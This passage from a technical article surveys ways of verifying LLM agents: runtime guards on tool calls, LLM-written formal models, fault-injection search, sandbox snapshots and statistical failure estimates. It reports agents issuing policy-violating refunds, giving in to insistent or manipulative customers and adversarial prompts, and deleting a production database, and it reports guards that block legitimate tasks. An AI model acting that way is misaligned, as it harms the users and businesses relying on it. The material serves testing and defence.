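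A proof is also useless if the rule is wrong. Agentproof's rule language has no operators that refer to the past, so one of the paper's example rules, "deploy approval", requires an approval after the deployment. By the paper's definition, the automaton reports a violation only if the agent deploys a second time before the approval arrives. An agent that pays first and checks the policy afterwards would satisfy a refund rule in this form.

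### Checking each call before it runs

Many agents have no such graph, because the model picks the next tool freely in a loop. For these, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built Agent-C, which checks every tool call before it runs. Developers write rules in a small language with predicates such as Before and After, and Agent-C translates them into logic. The refund rule would become

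∀t: refund(o) at step t ⇒ ∃t′ < t: check(o) at step t′ with the result "approved".

Here ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is".

When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record of the run and passes the record and the rules to Z3, a solver for logical formulas that can include numbers and text. Z3 checks whether the run could still end without breaking a rule. If not, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can restart from the beginning of the call, but with most commercial models it has to send the whole prompt again. After a fixed number of failed attempts, the agent gets an error message.

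Each check covers only the run in progress, but Kamath and colleagues prove that any run that has followed the rules so far will still follow them after Agent-C lets another call through. The proof holds for any model because it relies only on Agent-C never releasing a call that Z3 has not accepted. After rules, such as one requiring a model to close a file it has opened, are harder to enforce. Agent-C can't force the model to make the later call, so a run may end in an error with the file still open.

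The researchers tested Agent-C on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, plus 34 in which the customer tries to get something the policy forbids. With Agent-C, every run followed the encoded rules, as the theorem guarantees. The table therefore shows how often agents followed the policy without a guard, and how many ordinary tasks they completed.

| Agent and domain | Followed policy, no guard | Followed policy under attack, no guard | Completed tasks, no guard | Completed tasks, Agent-C |
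|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 23.5% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 47.1% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 78.4% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, retail | 23.5% | 52.9% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, airline | 34.7% | 62.1% | 12.0% | 39.3% |

These models date from 2025. Without a guard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a customer's PayPal account instead of the original credit card, although its prompt forbade this. Agent-C did not reduce the number of completed tasks for any of these agents. However, a task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so some of the improvement may come from tasks that unguarded agents had finished by breaking it. Most airline tasks still failed with the guard. The checks made tasks take 44% longer with Qwen3-32B,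 a larger open-weight model.

### Who writes the formal model?

Someone has to write the rules, and also the formal model unless a program like Agentproof can extract it. Several groups have tried using language models for this work.

Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues at J.P. Morgan tested the idea on plans from PlanBench, a planning benchmark, in *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025). They had a language model translate each plan into a Kripke structure, a transition system like the one for the refund agent, and its goal into temporal logic. The model checker NuSMV then checked whether the plan reached the goal. With GPT-5, 6.9% of the translations were unusable, and the verdict was right for 95.9% of the rest. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 directly whether each plan was valid, it was right 99.6% of the time. With the older GPT-4o, 35% of the translations were unusable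 and the verdict was right for 52% of the rest, while asking the model directly gave the right answer 80% of the time.

Using formal methods therefore made the answers worse, most likely because of translation errors. Some of GPT-5's formal models passed the check without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do. The model checker also had little chance to help in this test, because each plan was a fixed list of actions with no branches to search.

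*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) looks for translation errors by having a language model formalize the same written policy twice. One version is a formal model of what each tool requires and changes. The other is a list of checks for a particular task, such as calls that must or must not appear. Z3 then searches for runs of up to 16 steps on which the two versions disagree. Suppose the checks for a refund task require a policy check before the refund but omit the approval that the formal model requires. Z3 would find a run in which the policy service refuses and the agent pays the refund anyway. A language model then decides which version is wrong and repairs it, for up to five rounds.

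MANTRA generated 703 test cases from six manuals, and 285 made it into the final benchmark. Most of the others had unresolved conflicts, which the researchers did not review by hand. They inspected every case that passed and removed a few, but found none in which both versions contained the same mistake. Shared mistakes were the main danger because the same language model wrote both versions and could have misread the policy the same way twice.

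Formal models of existing software are harder to write. SysMoBench (2026), a benchmark described in an article for SIGOPS, a group for operating-systems research, tested whether leading language models could write formal models in TLA+ from the source code of eleven systems. Nearly all the results had correct syntax. To test whether they matched the code, the benchmark split recordings of real runs into single steps and used TLC to check whether the formal model allowed each one. The average score was about 46% on this test and about 41% on a test of important safety and liveness properties.

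Many of the formal models described the textbook version of an algorithm instead of the code. In ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates groups of servers, a server's new vote replaces its old one. Claude Sonnet's formal model kept both votes, so it contained states that the real system never enters, which can cause false alarms. It also could not process messages from a later election round, whereas a real server updates its round number and then processes them. This mistake is more dangerous because a search of the model would miss any errors in the states it leaves out, and those states occur in every election.

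These scores are for language models that write the formal model without further tools. Specula, a specialized agent by the same developers, now gets full marks for both conformance and properties on the benchmark's current tasks, but the conformance test covers only steps that occur in the recorded runs.

Rules for a guard are shorter than formal models of whole systems, and language models can write them well. When Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write Agent-C's retail rules from the policy text, an agent with these rules did as well as one with the handwritten rules. But Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, found defects in 37% of the candidate rules that a smaller model extracted from an airline's policy and in 13% of those from a retailer's. One rule required customers to log in before the agent did anything, which also blocked the two tools that perform the login. Comparing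 the rules with the list of tools caught such defects, but it missed a telecom rule with its meaning reversed, which blocked payment requests exactly when a bill was overdue. The researchers found this error by replaying recorded runs, where the rule refused 47 of 49 payment requests from successful runs.

Both rules would pass a check for safety violations, because a guard that blocks everything never lets a forbidden call through. The refund shop's developer should therefore also use the checker to confirm that the agent can still reach a legitimate refund. After the corrections, the guard reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke policy from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. A guard enforces its own rules without exception, so the remaining violations must come from differences between those rules and the reference version of the policy that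 the researchers used for scoring.

### Does this work only for easy rules?

A critic could object that this approach proves only what is easy to state, while the hard part of an agent's job is judgment. LeanGuard's results partly support this objection. Sankar and colleagues formalized only the parts of each policy that a guard on tool calls can enforce. In one benchmark's customer-service and travel runs, attacks whose harm was in the agent's written reply succeeded 30.2% of the time with the guard and 41.0% without it.

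A rule that looks mechanical can also require judgment. "Change an order only after the customer confirms" is easy to write in logic, but something has to decide whether "sure, I guess" is a confirmation. In the LeanGuard experiments, another language model made these decisions, sometimes wrongly, and the proof covers only what happens after its answer is recorded.

The best reply to the critic is that simple rules protect against many of the most damaging mistakes. The coding assistant that deleted a production database and the agent that made a purchase without confirmation both did damage through actions, and a guard can require confirmation for a deletion or a payment without understanding the conversation. Agents do break such rules. In LeanGuard's tests on a newer version of τ-bench, five Qwen models without a guard carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. With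 the guard, they carried out none. The guard stopped 1,702 calls, including 338 changes without the customer's confirmation, 268 calls involving something that didn't belong to the customer, and 551 that were merely invalid, mostly attempts to use tools that only the customer had. Agents that received an explanation of each refusal completed 70.9% of their tasks, against 72.7% without the guard, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

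Strict guards can reduce task completion by much more than that. In a second benchmark, LeanGuard let agents read data but not change it, and the share of harmless tasks they completed fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but agents found other unsafe routes and in most settings completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Dantas and colleagues warn that this result comes from a single study. Guarding every irreversible action would close those routes but might leave the agent no way to finish the task.

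The approach works best when an agent has a few narrow tools. A coding agent with a command line can do almost anything through a single tool, and LeanGuard blocks tools whose effects it can't determine. The developer of such an agent can still prove something useful by limiting what its commands can reach. If the agent runs on a machine with no access to the production database, no command it writes can delete that database.

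## How much of a tool-use tree can be explored?

A guard can block a forbidden refund even if nobody has explored what the model might do, but a simple guard can't ensure that the agent tells a customer the truth about a payment that timed out. To find out how the agent behaves in such situations, a tester has to run it through many branches of the tree, and the number of branches grows quickly.

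Suppose an agent makes ten tool calls, and each call can return a normal result, return an error or time out. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of outcomes. If the tester also samples three replies from the model for each call and follows all of them, every call has nine continuations, and the number of sequences rises to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion.

Most of the 59,049 sequences are unrealistic, because on average two thirds of the calls in a sequence go wrong. If the tester allows at most two abnormal outcomes in a run, 201 sequences remain, of which one has no abnormal outcomes, 20 have one and 180 have two. For n calls the total is 2n² + 1, so a run of 50 calls has 5,001 such sequences, compared with about 7 × 10²³ without the limit.

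These counts are approximate because agents act differently after a fault. The refund agent might repeat a failed call, which makes the run longer, or apologize and stop, in which case a fault planned for the eighth call never happens. The tester therefore can't write out all the sequences in advance, and has to inject a fault at one call, see what the agent does, and then plan the next fault.

### Ways to limit the search

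The simplest way to limit the search is by depth, as in bounded model checking. With three outcomes per call, the first five calls have only 243 outcome sequences, however long the run is. Searching them could find the unchecked refund, which happens early, but not a failure that takes longer to develop. The data loss in Amazon's DynamoDB took at least 35 steps, and a search to that depth, also with three outcomes per step, would have to cover about 5 × 10¹⁶ sequences.

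Limiting the number of unusual events lets the search follow each run to its end. The idea comes from testing concurrent programs, in which several threads (separate sequences of instructions) take turns on a processor. Some errors appear only if one thread interrupts another at a particular moment. In *Iterative Context Bounding for Systematic Testing of Multithreaded Programs*, Musuvathi and Qadeer therefore search the runs with the fewest switches between threads first, then gradually allow more. In the real applications they tested, two switches were enough to expose every known bug.

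The amount of computation this method needs depends mostly on the limit. Qadeer and Rehof (2005) proved that, for programs whose variables are all true or false, the computation grows polynomially with the size of the program but exponentially with the number of switches. The agent's tree grows similarly. With 50 calls, allowing a third abnormal outcome raises the number of sequences from 5,001 to 161,801.

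Even with only two switches, four threads of 10,000 instructions each have over a billion possible schedules, which can be too many to search exhaustively. Musuvathi and Qadeer's testing tool, CHESS, reduces this number by switching only at instructions that coordinate the threads. A tester of agents could likewise inject faults only into calls that matter for the property being tested. If four of the 50 calls are policy checks or refunds, the tester needs to run only 33 sequences instead of 5,001.

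The tester also has to decide what counts as an unusual event. The unchecked refund happens only if there is a timeout, the customer insists and the agent gives in. If all three count, a search limited to two unusual events misses the failure. If the tester scripts an insistent customer from the start, only two unusual events remain, the timeout and the agent's reply, so the search includes the failure.

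A careful search of this kind may not always beat random testing. *Concurrency Testing Using Schedule Bounding*, an independent study of 52 buggy programs, found that limiting departures from a default schedule worked better than limiting interruptions. But in a later version, Thomson, Donaldson and Betts (2015) report that in 18 of the programs, random scheduling exposed the bugs half the time. They advise researchers not to use trivial programs as evidence for new methods.

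Random tests can also concentrate on unusual events. *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* describes a scheduler for programs with n threads and k steps. If a bug depends on d constraints on the order of steps, each run finds it with a probability of at least 1/(nkᵈ⁻¹). For two threads, 50 steps and two constraints, that is 1 in 100. Similarly, a tester of agents could randomly pick, for each run, one of the 180 ways to place two faults, each an error or a timeout, in ten calls. Any particular pair would then have a 1 in 180 chance of appearing in a run. If errors and timeouts each occur in 0.5% of calls, that pair would occur naturally in about 1 run in 40,000.

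A tester who can estimate how likely each branch is can instead drop any branch with a probability below, say, 1 in 10,000. This keeps the search small, because at most 10,000 sequences of the same length can each have a probability that high. The unchecked refund, at exactly 1 in 10,000, would just be kept. But the method fails for long runs, because every individual sequence is improbable. With the same fault rates, a run of 500 calls has a 0.7% chance of containing no faults, and any particular sequence with one fault has a probability of about 1 in 30,000. The search would follow only the fault-free sequence to the end and discard more than 99% of the probability.

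The tester can also limit which combinations of conditions to try, using a method called pairwise testing. Suppose there are ten conditions with three possible values each, such as the customer's mood, the age of the order and the result of the policy check. Trying every combination takes 59,049 cases, but 15 well-chosen cases include every pair of values at least once. At least one would combine a timeout with an insistent customer, though the tester would have to repeat it a few times to see the agent give in. Pairwise testing works best for conditions that the tester sets at the start. If the ten conditions were the outcomes of ten successive calls, most calls in a typical case would fail, and the agent would probably give up before reaching the later ones.

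### Sparse sampling

A tool can return too many different results for a search to try them all. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001) showed in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* that for some purposes it doesn't have to. Their algorithm chooses a good action using a simulator, which takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state.

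The algorithm tries each of the k available actions C times, which gives kC next states. It repeats this from each new state until it reaches depth H. It then works backwards from the deepest states, whose future value it sets to zero. It estimates the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the average value of the C states that followed, with that average reduced slightly because later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the value of its best action.

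The amount of computation is proportional to (kC)ᴴ and doesn't depend on the number of states. C samples estimate an average about equally well whether there are a hundred possible next states or a billion, just as a poll of 1,000 people works about as well in a large country as in a small one. Kearns and colleagues prove that the chosen action is near-optimal even if the sampled tree contains only a vanishing fraction of the full tree.

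But the number of simulator calls grows exponentially with depth. With four actions and ten samples of each, five steps take about 100 million calls, and ten steps take about 10¹⁶. The proof requires even more calls. Suppose rewards are at most 1, each step's reward counts for 10% less than the previous step's, and the user accepts an error of a tenth of the maximum total reward. The paper's formulas then give a depth of 79 and about 57 billion samples per action.

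Merging identical states at the same depth can greatly reduce the computation a search needs, because the tree never gets wider than the number of reachable states. However, an agent's growing prompt usually prevents such merges. Kearns and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in every case. In their example, H two-way choices lead to 2ᴴ final states, only one of which has a reward, and nothing along the way indicates which one. Finding it takes on the order of 2ᴴ simulator calls, or a million for 20 choices. A failure that occurs only after one exact sequence of events, with no earlier sign of trouble, is just as hard to find.

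A tester could use sparse sampling to find out which customer behavior costs the shop most on average, by treating the customer's messages as the actions and everything else as chance. Determining whether a failure is possible, or how likely it can become, is a different problem. *Scalable Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2013) notes that sparse sampling algorithms don't attempt to solve the standard model-checking problems for these processes. Rare outcomes barely affect an average, and a small sample usually misses them. If the policy check times out 1% of the time, ten samples of it have a 90% chance of containing no timeout, in which case the tree lacks the branch with the unchecked refund.

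### What does it cost to go back?

Exploring a tree means returning to earlier states to try a different branch. A tester who can't save states has to start from the beginning each time. For ten calls and at most two faults, running the 201 sequences separately takes 2,010 model replies, while running each shared beginning only once takes 580. For 50 calls, the totals are 250,050 and 80,900.

The agent's context is easy to restore, because the harness can cut off the prompt at an earlier point. The environment is harder to restore, because a coding agent may have deleted files, installed packages and left programs running. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents a sandbox (an isolated environment for the agent's commands) that restores the files and the memory of running programs together. If a sandbox restored only the files, a running program could still have in memory the contents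 of a file that no longer exists.

DeltaBox is fast because it stores only what has changed. In the researchers' recordings of coding agents, each step changed an average of 12.2% of the program memory and about 0.005% of the files. To save a state, DeltaBox freezes the current layer of file changes, adds an empty layer on top, and keeps a frozen copy of the running program that shares its unchanged memory with the original. To return to a saved state, it switches to the older layers and starts a new program from the frozen copy.

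| Method | Time to save a state | Time to restore it |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |
| E2B | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| CubeSandbox | 840 ms | 644 ms |
| Copying the files and repeating all commands | 313 ms | 14,221 ms |

In tree searches using the sandboxes E2B and CubeSandbox, which save whole virtual machines, saving and restoring states took 39–51% of the total time. With DeltaBox, it took 1–2%, partly because DeltaBox saves states while the agent waits for the model's reply.

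These searches still examined very little of the tree. Each ran for 30 iterations, tried at most two continuations from any state, and reached a depth of 15. A full tree of that shape has 65,535 states, so each search visited less than 0.05% of them. Almost all the remaining time went into model replies and the agent's commands, which a faster sandbox can't shorten.

DeltaBox requires a special operating-system module, which testers often can't install on shared computers. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a running environment without such a module. For a chip-design program, it cuts the copying time from 86.5 seconds to 1.03 seconds.

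Large databases are still a bottleneck. Some newer databases let users create branches, which are separate copies that share their unchanged data. *BranchBench* (Ang, Durand and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these and two methods using ordinary PostgreSQL on five simulated agent workloads. No system completed all five within two hours. In a tree search of 1,000 steps, Neon completed 33 and Dolt completed 170. Neon gives each branch its own computing resources and allows only 20 active branches at once. Dolt creates branches almost instantly, but reading from them gets slower as branches and changes accumulate.

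Ordinary PostgreSQL did complete two of the workloads, including a simulation with 1,000 branches, because the agent discarded each branch right after evaluating it. A tester who finishes and grades each branch before starting the next could often do the same. The refund shop's test database can also be small enough to copy in full.

External services are a bigger problem than databases, since restoring a sandbox can't recall an email or reverse a payment. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that DeltaBox undoes nothing outside the sandbox. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles some remote changes with compensating actions. Before an agent changes a database record, for example, the system stores the old values so it can restore them later. All of the system's state management, including this step, added only 1–3% to the completion time in system and database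 administration tasks.

However, compensation doesn't always restore the original state. If the refund agent pays a customer and the tester then charges the money back, the customer's account shows two transactions instead of none. Ang, Huang and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Agentic Data Environments* that external services must either offer access to earlier versions of their state or be replaced by recordings and simulations. A simulation is the obvious choice for a payment service, but the test can then reveal only how the agent reacts to faults that the simulation includes.

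### Faults that look like normal results

An agent can at least detect a failure that produces an error message. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, studied faults that produce no such message. A service might ignore part of a request, report success and return a plausible but wrong answer. Of 15 public research services they tested, 11 did this in response to at least one ordinary mistake, such as a misnamed filter or a typo in a date, and one returned a count 691 times too large.

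The researchers then injected such faults into a simulated catalog of 400 records. They asked agents how many records met two or three conditions, and the faulty service returned the same wrong count every time an agent asked. Agents based on seven open-weight models reported a wrong number in 74.0% of these runs, ranging from 32% for the best model to 87% for the worst. Without faults, the agents answered correctly 84.9% of the time. Three frontier models from 2026 did only slightly better with faults, reporting wrong numbers in 70.2% of runs.

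A harness can detect some of these faults with extra queries. Suppose the catalog has 120 blood samples, 30 of them from mice, and the service ignores the species filter. The harness asks for the number of blood samples from mice and gets 120. It then asks for the number that are not from mice and gets 120 again. The two counts should add up to the total number of blood samples, 120, but they add up to 240, so the service can't have answered both queries correctly.

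Warning the agent about a failed check barely helped, as 70.1% of answers were still wrong. Telling it that it could also answer "cannot be determined" reduced the average error rate to 18.2%, though individual models ranged from 0% to 59%. When the harness withheld the suspicious number, only 1.7% of answers were wrong, but in most of those runs the agent gave no number and so did not complete the task.

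The silent faults show that tool faults matter, which a tester might miss after seeing only that most models coped well with the faults Rabanser and colleagues injected. Silent faults also matter for the proofs about guards, because those proofs assume that the facts a guard reads are correct. If the policy service ignored the order number and returned an approval for a different order, the refund shop's guard would record the approval and let the refund go through.

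Including a silent fault as a fourth outcome for every call raises the number of sequences for ten calls from 59,049 to 1,048,576. If at most two calls have abnormal outcomes, the number rises only from 201 to 436. A lasting fault adds even fewer sequences, because a single event affects every later call to the same tool. With four tools and three types of fault, there are 12 ways for one tool to be faulty throughout a run.

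### Searching for the worst conditions

A tester can look first where the agent seems likely to fail, instead of treating all branches within a limit equally. Engineers have used one such method, adaptive stress testing, on aircraft collision-avoidance systems and self-driving cars. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues apply it to language models that make decisions such as when to change lanes in a driving simulator.

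The researchers freeze the simulation at one moment and change what the model receives. The search can remove information about position, speed, acceleration or lane, add noise to the measurements, reorder the details, remove worked examples, and choose between a cautious and an aggressive system prompt. If at least one of the four types of sensor information remains, there are 15 combinations of them and 2 × 15 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 240 prompt settings in total. Testing each setting five times in 20 traffic situations takes 24,000 replies, which the researchers say can cost more than $100.

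To avoid trying every setting, they use Monte Carlo tree search. The program repeatedly picks a promising combination of changes, adds one more change, samples the model's decisions, and uses the result to choose where to look next. It needs a score for how undesirable the decisions are. One option is their entropy,

−Σ (Cₐ/N) log(Cₐ/N),

where Cₐ is the number of the N sampled decisions that chose action a. It is zero if the model always makes the same decision and higher when the decisions vary. Another option is to score the consequences in the simulator, such as crashes. The search receives a reward whenever a change makes the score worse.

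The choice of score matters because inconsistency isn't always dangerous, and a model that crashes every time is consistent. For the refund agent, a better score would be the share of replies that request an unapproved refund. Suppose the search starts with a timed-out check and an insistent customer, and this share is 20% on average. If it rises to 58% when the customer also claims a manager's approval, the search would keep that claim and try further changes.

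This works only if partial progress raises the score. If two changes are harmless separately and dangerous together, the score doesn't rise until the search happens to combine them. With many such changes, the search is hard for the same reason as in Kearns and colleagues' example with one hidden reward.

A company could easily pay to try all 240 settings. Guided search becomes more valuable as the number of possible changes grows, because ten more yes-or-no changes would turn 240 settings into 245,760. But because the search is designed to find failures, the share of failures among the settings it tries can't be used as the overall failure rate.

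### Starting from a deep state

Another way to save work is to start the test at the point of interest. Peng, Tao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *StatePortal* on software with graphical interfaces, mostly games. An agent that had to click through from the first screen to the situation under test completed none of the 61 tasks in any trial. An agent that started from a restored state completed 10.4% of trials, and one that also carried out the tested action through the program's internal interface completed 27.5%.

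Those rates are low partly because the starting states were often wrong. A language model built each one from the program's source code and a description of the test, and the agent had a correct starting state in only 36.6% of trials. But working states were reusable. In 1,361 replays of 112 saved tests, 98.9% produced the same verdict without calling a language model.

These experiments tested ordinary software. When the tester is testing an agent, the model still has to write new replies after the starting point, but the tester no longer has to rerun everything before it. For the refund agent, the tester can prepare a conversation in which the check has just timed out and the customer is insisting. Since the agent gives in 20% of the time, 14 replies have a 96% chance of including an unchecked refund. Without the prepared state, the tester would need about 30,000 full conversations for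 a 95% chance.

The prepared state has to be realistic. If the tester writes the agent's earlier messages by hand, the model may respond differently than it would to its own words. The combination of conversation, database and pending events must also be one that could occur, or a failure found there may be a false alarm. Saving states from recorded runs avoids both problems, but limits the tester to situations that have already come up.

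### A budget in model calls

Suppose the tester saves the state before each model reply, samples 30 replies from it, and groups them by the action they request. The search follows the most common action and up to two others from each state. Each call again returns a normal result, an error or a timeout. Errors, timeouts and less common actions all count as unusual events, and the search allows at most two of these per run. After t calls, there are at most 8t² + 1 possible histories.

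For ten calls, these add up to 2,290 states in which the model has to reply. The refund tester runs the search three times, with scripts for a patient customer, an insistent one, and one who claims to have a manager's approval. That makes 6,870 states and 206,100 replies. At three seconds each, the replies would take about a week if run one after another, or less than two hours with 100 running in parallel.

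Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex agent run at $5 to $15. If we assume such a run has 500 calls, each reply costs 1 to 3 cents. Short refund conversations should cost less per reply.

| Search | States | Model replies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund agent, 10 calls, three customers, at most two unusual events | 6,870 | 206,100 | $2,100–6,200 |
| 50 calls, at most two unusual events | 323,450 | 9.7 million | $97,000–291,000 |
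| 500 calls, at most one unusual event | 499,500 | 15 million | $150,000–450,000 |
| 500 calls, at most two unusual events | 332 million | 10 billion | $100–300 million |
| 100 saved states, the next 5 calls from each, at most two unusual events | 24,500 | 735,000 | $7,400–22,000 |

The search for the refund agent is feasible, and it would almost certainly find the unchecked refund, since the chance that the agent never gives in across 30 replies is about 0.1%. Ordinary sampling would find the same failure with a similar number of replies, because 30,000 conversations take about 150,000 replies. But the search also finds much rarer failures without needing more replies. Suppose the agent breaks its rule only after one particular error, one particular timeout and an insistent customer. With the fault rates used above, those three events coincide in about 1 conversation in 800,000, but the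 search still covers that state. If the agent breaks the rule there at least 10% of the time, 30 replies have a 96% chance of showing it.

The search can still miss actions that are rare even in the right state. An action with a probability of 1% has a 74% chance of not appearing in 30 replies. Sorting replies by action also ignores differences in wording that might affect what the agent does later.

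The search is not feasible for a run of 500 calls. Even the version that costs at least $100 million would leave out most real runs, because it allows at most two unusual events. If 1% of calls fail, a 500-call run has five faults on average, and 88% of runs have more than two. Allowing more unusual events would cost even more.

The tester can explore the next few calls from 100 saved states, chosen from recorded runs just before the agent deletes, pays for or publishes something. If the tester includes the relevant faults, this would show how the agent reacts when one of those actions times out or when a silent fault has corrupted the information the agent based it on. But if a mistake takes 200 calls to develop, the search will find it only if one of the recorded runs had already started to go wrong.

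## Can enumeration and sampling be combined in one estimate?

A search that forces timeouts and errors can find failures that ordinary sampling would almost never reach, but the share of forced runs that fail isn't a failure rate. To get a rate, the tester can divide all conversations into branches that don't overlap, test each branch separately, and weight the results by how often each branch occurs. If branch i has probability wᵢ and the agent fails in a share pᵢ of the runs there, the total failure rate is

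p = Σ wᵢpᵢ.

A tester can combine the two by listing what the environment can do and sampling the model's responses. Statisticians call the result a stratified estimate. For the refund agent, three branches are enough. Each range in the last column is a 95% confidence interval.

| Branch | Probability | Test result | Unchecked refunds per 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check returns an answer | 99% | No failures in 1,000 runs | 0 to 30 |
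| The check times out and the customer accepts the delay | 0.95% | No failures in 400 runs | 0 to 0.7 |
| The check times out and the customer insists | 0.05% | 20 failures in 100 runs | 0.6 to 1.5 |

When the tester forces both rare events in the last branch, 14 runs are usually enough to find the unchecked refund, but measuring its rate takes more. If 20 of 100 runs fail, the tester can estimate that the agent gives in between 13% and 29% of the time. Multiplying by 0.0005 gives the range in the table. An equally precise estimate would take about 250,000 ordinary conversations.

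### The common branch limits the total

The first row is much less precise than the other two. Its 1,000 clean runs allow up to 30 unchecked refunds in 10,000 conversations. The upper limit for the whole agent is therefore above 30, and further forced timeouts can't lower it.

This is true of any stratified test without failures. Let nᵢ be the number of runs in branch i. The chance that all runs are clean is about e^(−Σnᵢpᵢ), so a clean result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any failure rates for which Σnᵢpᵢ is at most 3. The total Σwᵢpᵢ is largest when all the failures are in the branch with the highest ratio wᵢ/nᵢ, which makes the upper limit

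3 × max(wᵢ/nᵢ).

For a fixed number of runs N, this limit is lowest when the tester divides the runs in proportion to the branch probabilities, which gives 3/N, the same as an ordinary test. Forcing rare events therefore helps the tester find and measure failures in the branches they thought of, but not rule out failures elsewhere.

A proof can rule out failures in a branch without any runs. Suppose the shop's harness blocks unapproved refunds except when the policy service is down, so that an outage doesn't hold up every customer. A model checker can then prove that an unapproved refund requires a timeout, so the first branch contributes exactly zero. The tester adds the limits for the other two branches, each set at 97.5% confidence so that both hold with at least 95% confidence. The 500 forced runs then show that the agent issues at most 2.3 unchecked refunds in 10,000 conversations. To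 get the same limit from ordinary sampling, the tester would need about 13,000 conversations without a failure, and this agent has a 73% chance of failing at least once in that many.

### Errors in the branch probabilities

An error in a branch's probability causes a proportional error in the estimate. If customers hit a timeout and insist twice as often as the shop believes, the estimate will be half the true rate, no matter how many forced runs the shop does.

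Suppose the shop counts ten such conversations in a log of 20,000. That gives the assumed 0.05%, but the true share could be from 0.024% to 0.092%. The typical error of the final estimate is 37%. Another thousand forced runs would reduce it only to 32%, while a longer log would help much more. The log also has to come from a similar agent because, although timeouts don't depend on what the agent writes, a customer is more likely to insist after a curt message than after an apology.

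Some events have no fixed probability. *An Abstract Monte-Carlo Method for the Analysis of Probabilistic Programs*, which introduced an early method for combining program analysis with random testing, notes that a programmer may know only the range of an input's possible values. The tester can then assume the worst case. In the earlier example, the agent gave in 58% of the time when an insistent customer claimed to have a manager's approval. If customers can make this claim whenever they like, the branch contributes up to 0.0005 × 0.58, or 2.9 in 10,000. If they can also choose to insist after every timeout, the limit rises to 58 in 10,000.

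### Dividing the work between proof and sampling

*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents DiSE, a tool that automates this kind of estimate for ordinary programs. DiSE divides the possible inputs into regions according to which branches of the program they follow. If a solver can prove that every input in a region gives the same result, DiSE needs no more runs there. Otherwise it samples inputs from the region. At each point it chooses the step expected to reduce error the most for the computation required.

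In one example, a monitor always reports "safe" for inputs below 50, which make up 99.43% of real use. A single solver call establishes this for all of those inputs. DiSE then samples only from the remaining 0.57%, where a run is about 176 times as informative as a run on a random input.

The guaranteed margin of error has three parts:

- the sampling error in each sampled region, weighted by the region's probability
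- the total probability of regions that DiSE has neither settled nor sampled
- the total error in the regions' probabilities.

The second part is the probability of any region the tester didn't explore. It counts in full because the agent might always fail there. If the refund tester skipped the customers who accept a delay, who appear in 0.95% of conversations, the margin would grow by 95 in 10,000. The third part is also cautious. If timeouts occurred in 2% of conversations instead of the assumed 1%, the errors in the three branch probabilities would add up to 2 percentage points, or 200 in 10,000, but the agent's actual failure rate would rise only from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

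Ray and Thakkar compared DiSE with its two ingredients on 126 programs from a software verification competition.

| Method | Programs with an exact result | Median margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling only | 0 | 0.05 percentage points |
| Proof only | 51 | 4.3 percentage points |
| DiSE | 59 | 0.3 percentage points |

Sampling had the smallest median margin and beat DiSE on 62 of the programs, partly because many of the rates were close to zero, where sampling's intervals are narrow. DiSE's advantage was clearer when the rate of a rare event had to be compared with a strict limit. For an event with a probability of 0.67%, DiSE needed about 520 runs to determine whether the rate was above or below a threshold. Ordinary sampling couldn't determine this within 200,000 runs once the threshold was within 0.05 percentage points of the true rate.

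These programs were deterministic and took whole numbers as inputs. The competition's programs come without information about how often each input occurs, so the researchers had to make it up. The third part of the margin was therefore zero throughout, but it could be the largest part for an agent.

*Hybrid Statistical Estimation of Mutual Information and its Application to Information Flow* (2018) describes an older tool that divides the work in a way that would suit agents better. The tool follows every path through a program exactly until it reaches a statement marked for simulation, then saves the program's state and samples from there. A tester could similarly enumerate the harness's decisions and the tool results, and sample only the model's replies.

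### Statistical model checking

To estimate the rate in each branch, the tester has to decide which runs failed. In statistical model checking, the tester writes the property as a logical formula, and a program runs the system many times, checks the formula on each run, and applies a statistical test to the results. Dantas and colleagues describe a logic called PCTL for stating such requirements. For the refund agent, the requirement could be

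P≥0.9999 [(¬refund) W approved],

which means that with a probability of at least 99.99%, no refund comes before an approval.

The example agent meets this requirement with no margin, so no finite sample can reliably distinguish it from an agent that narrowly fails. Legay and Delahaye (2010) explain in *Statistical Model Checking* that the tester therefore chooses a range around the threshold in which either verdict is acceptable. The program can then use a fixed number of runs or Wald's sequential test.

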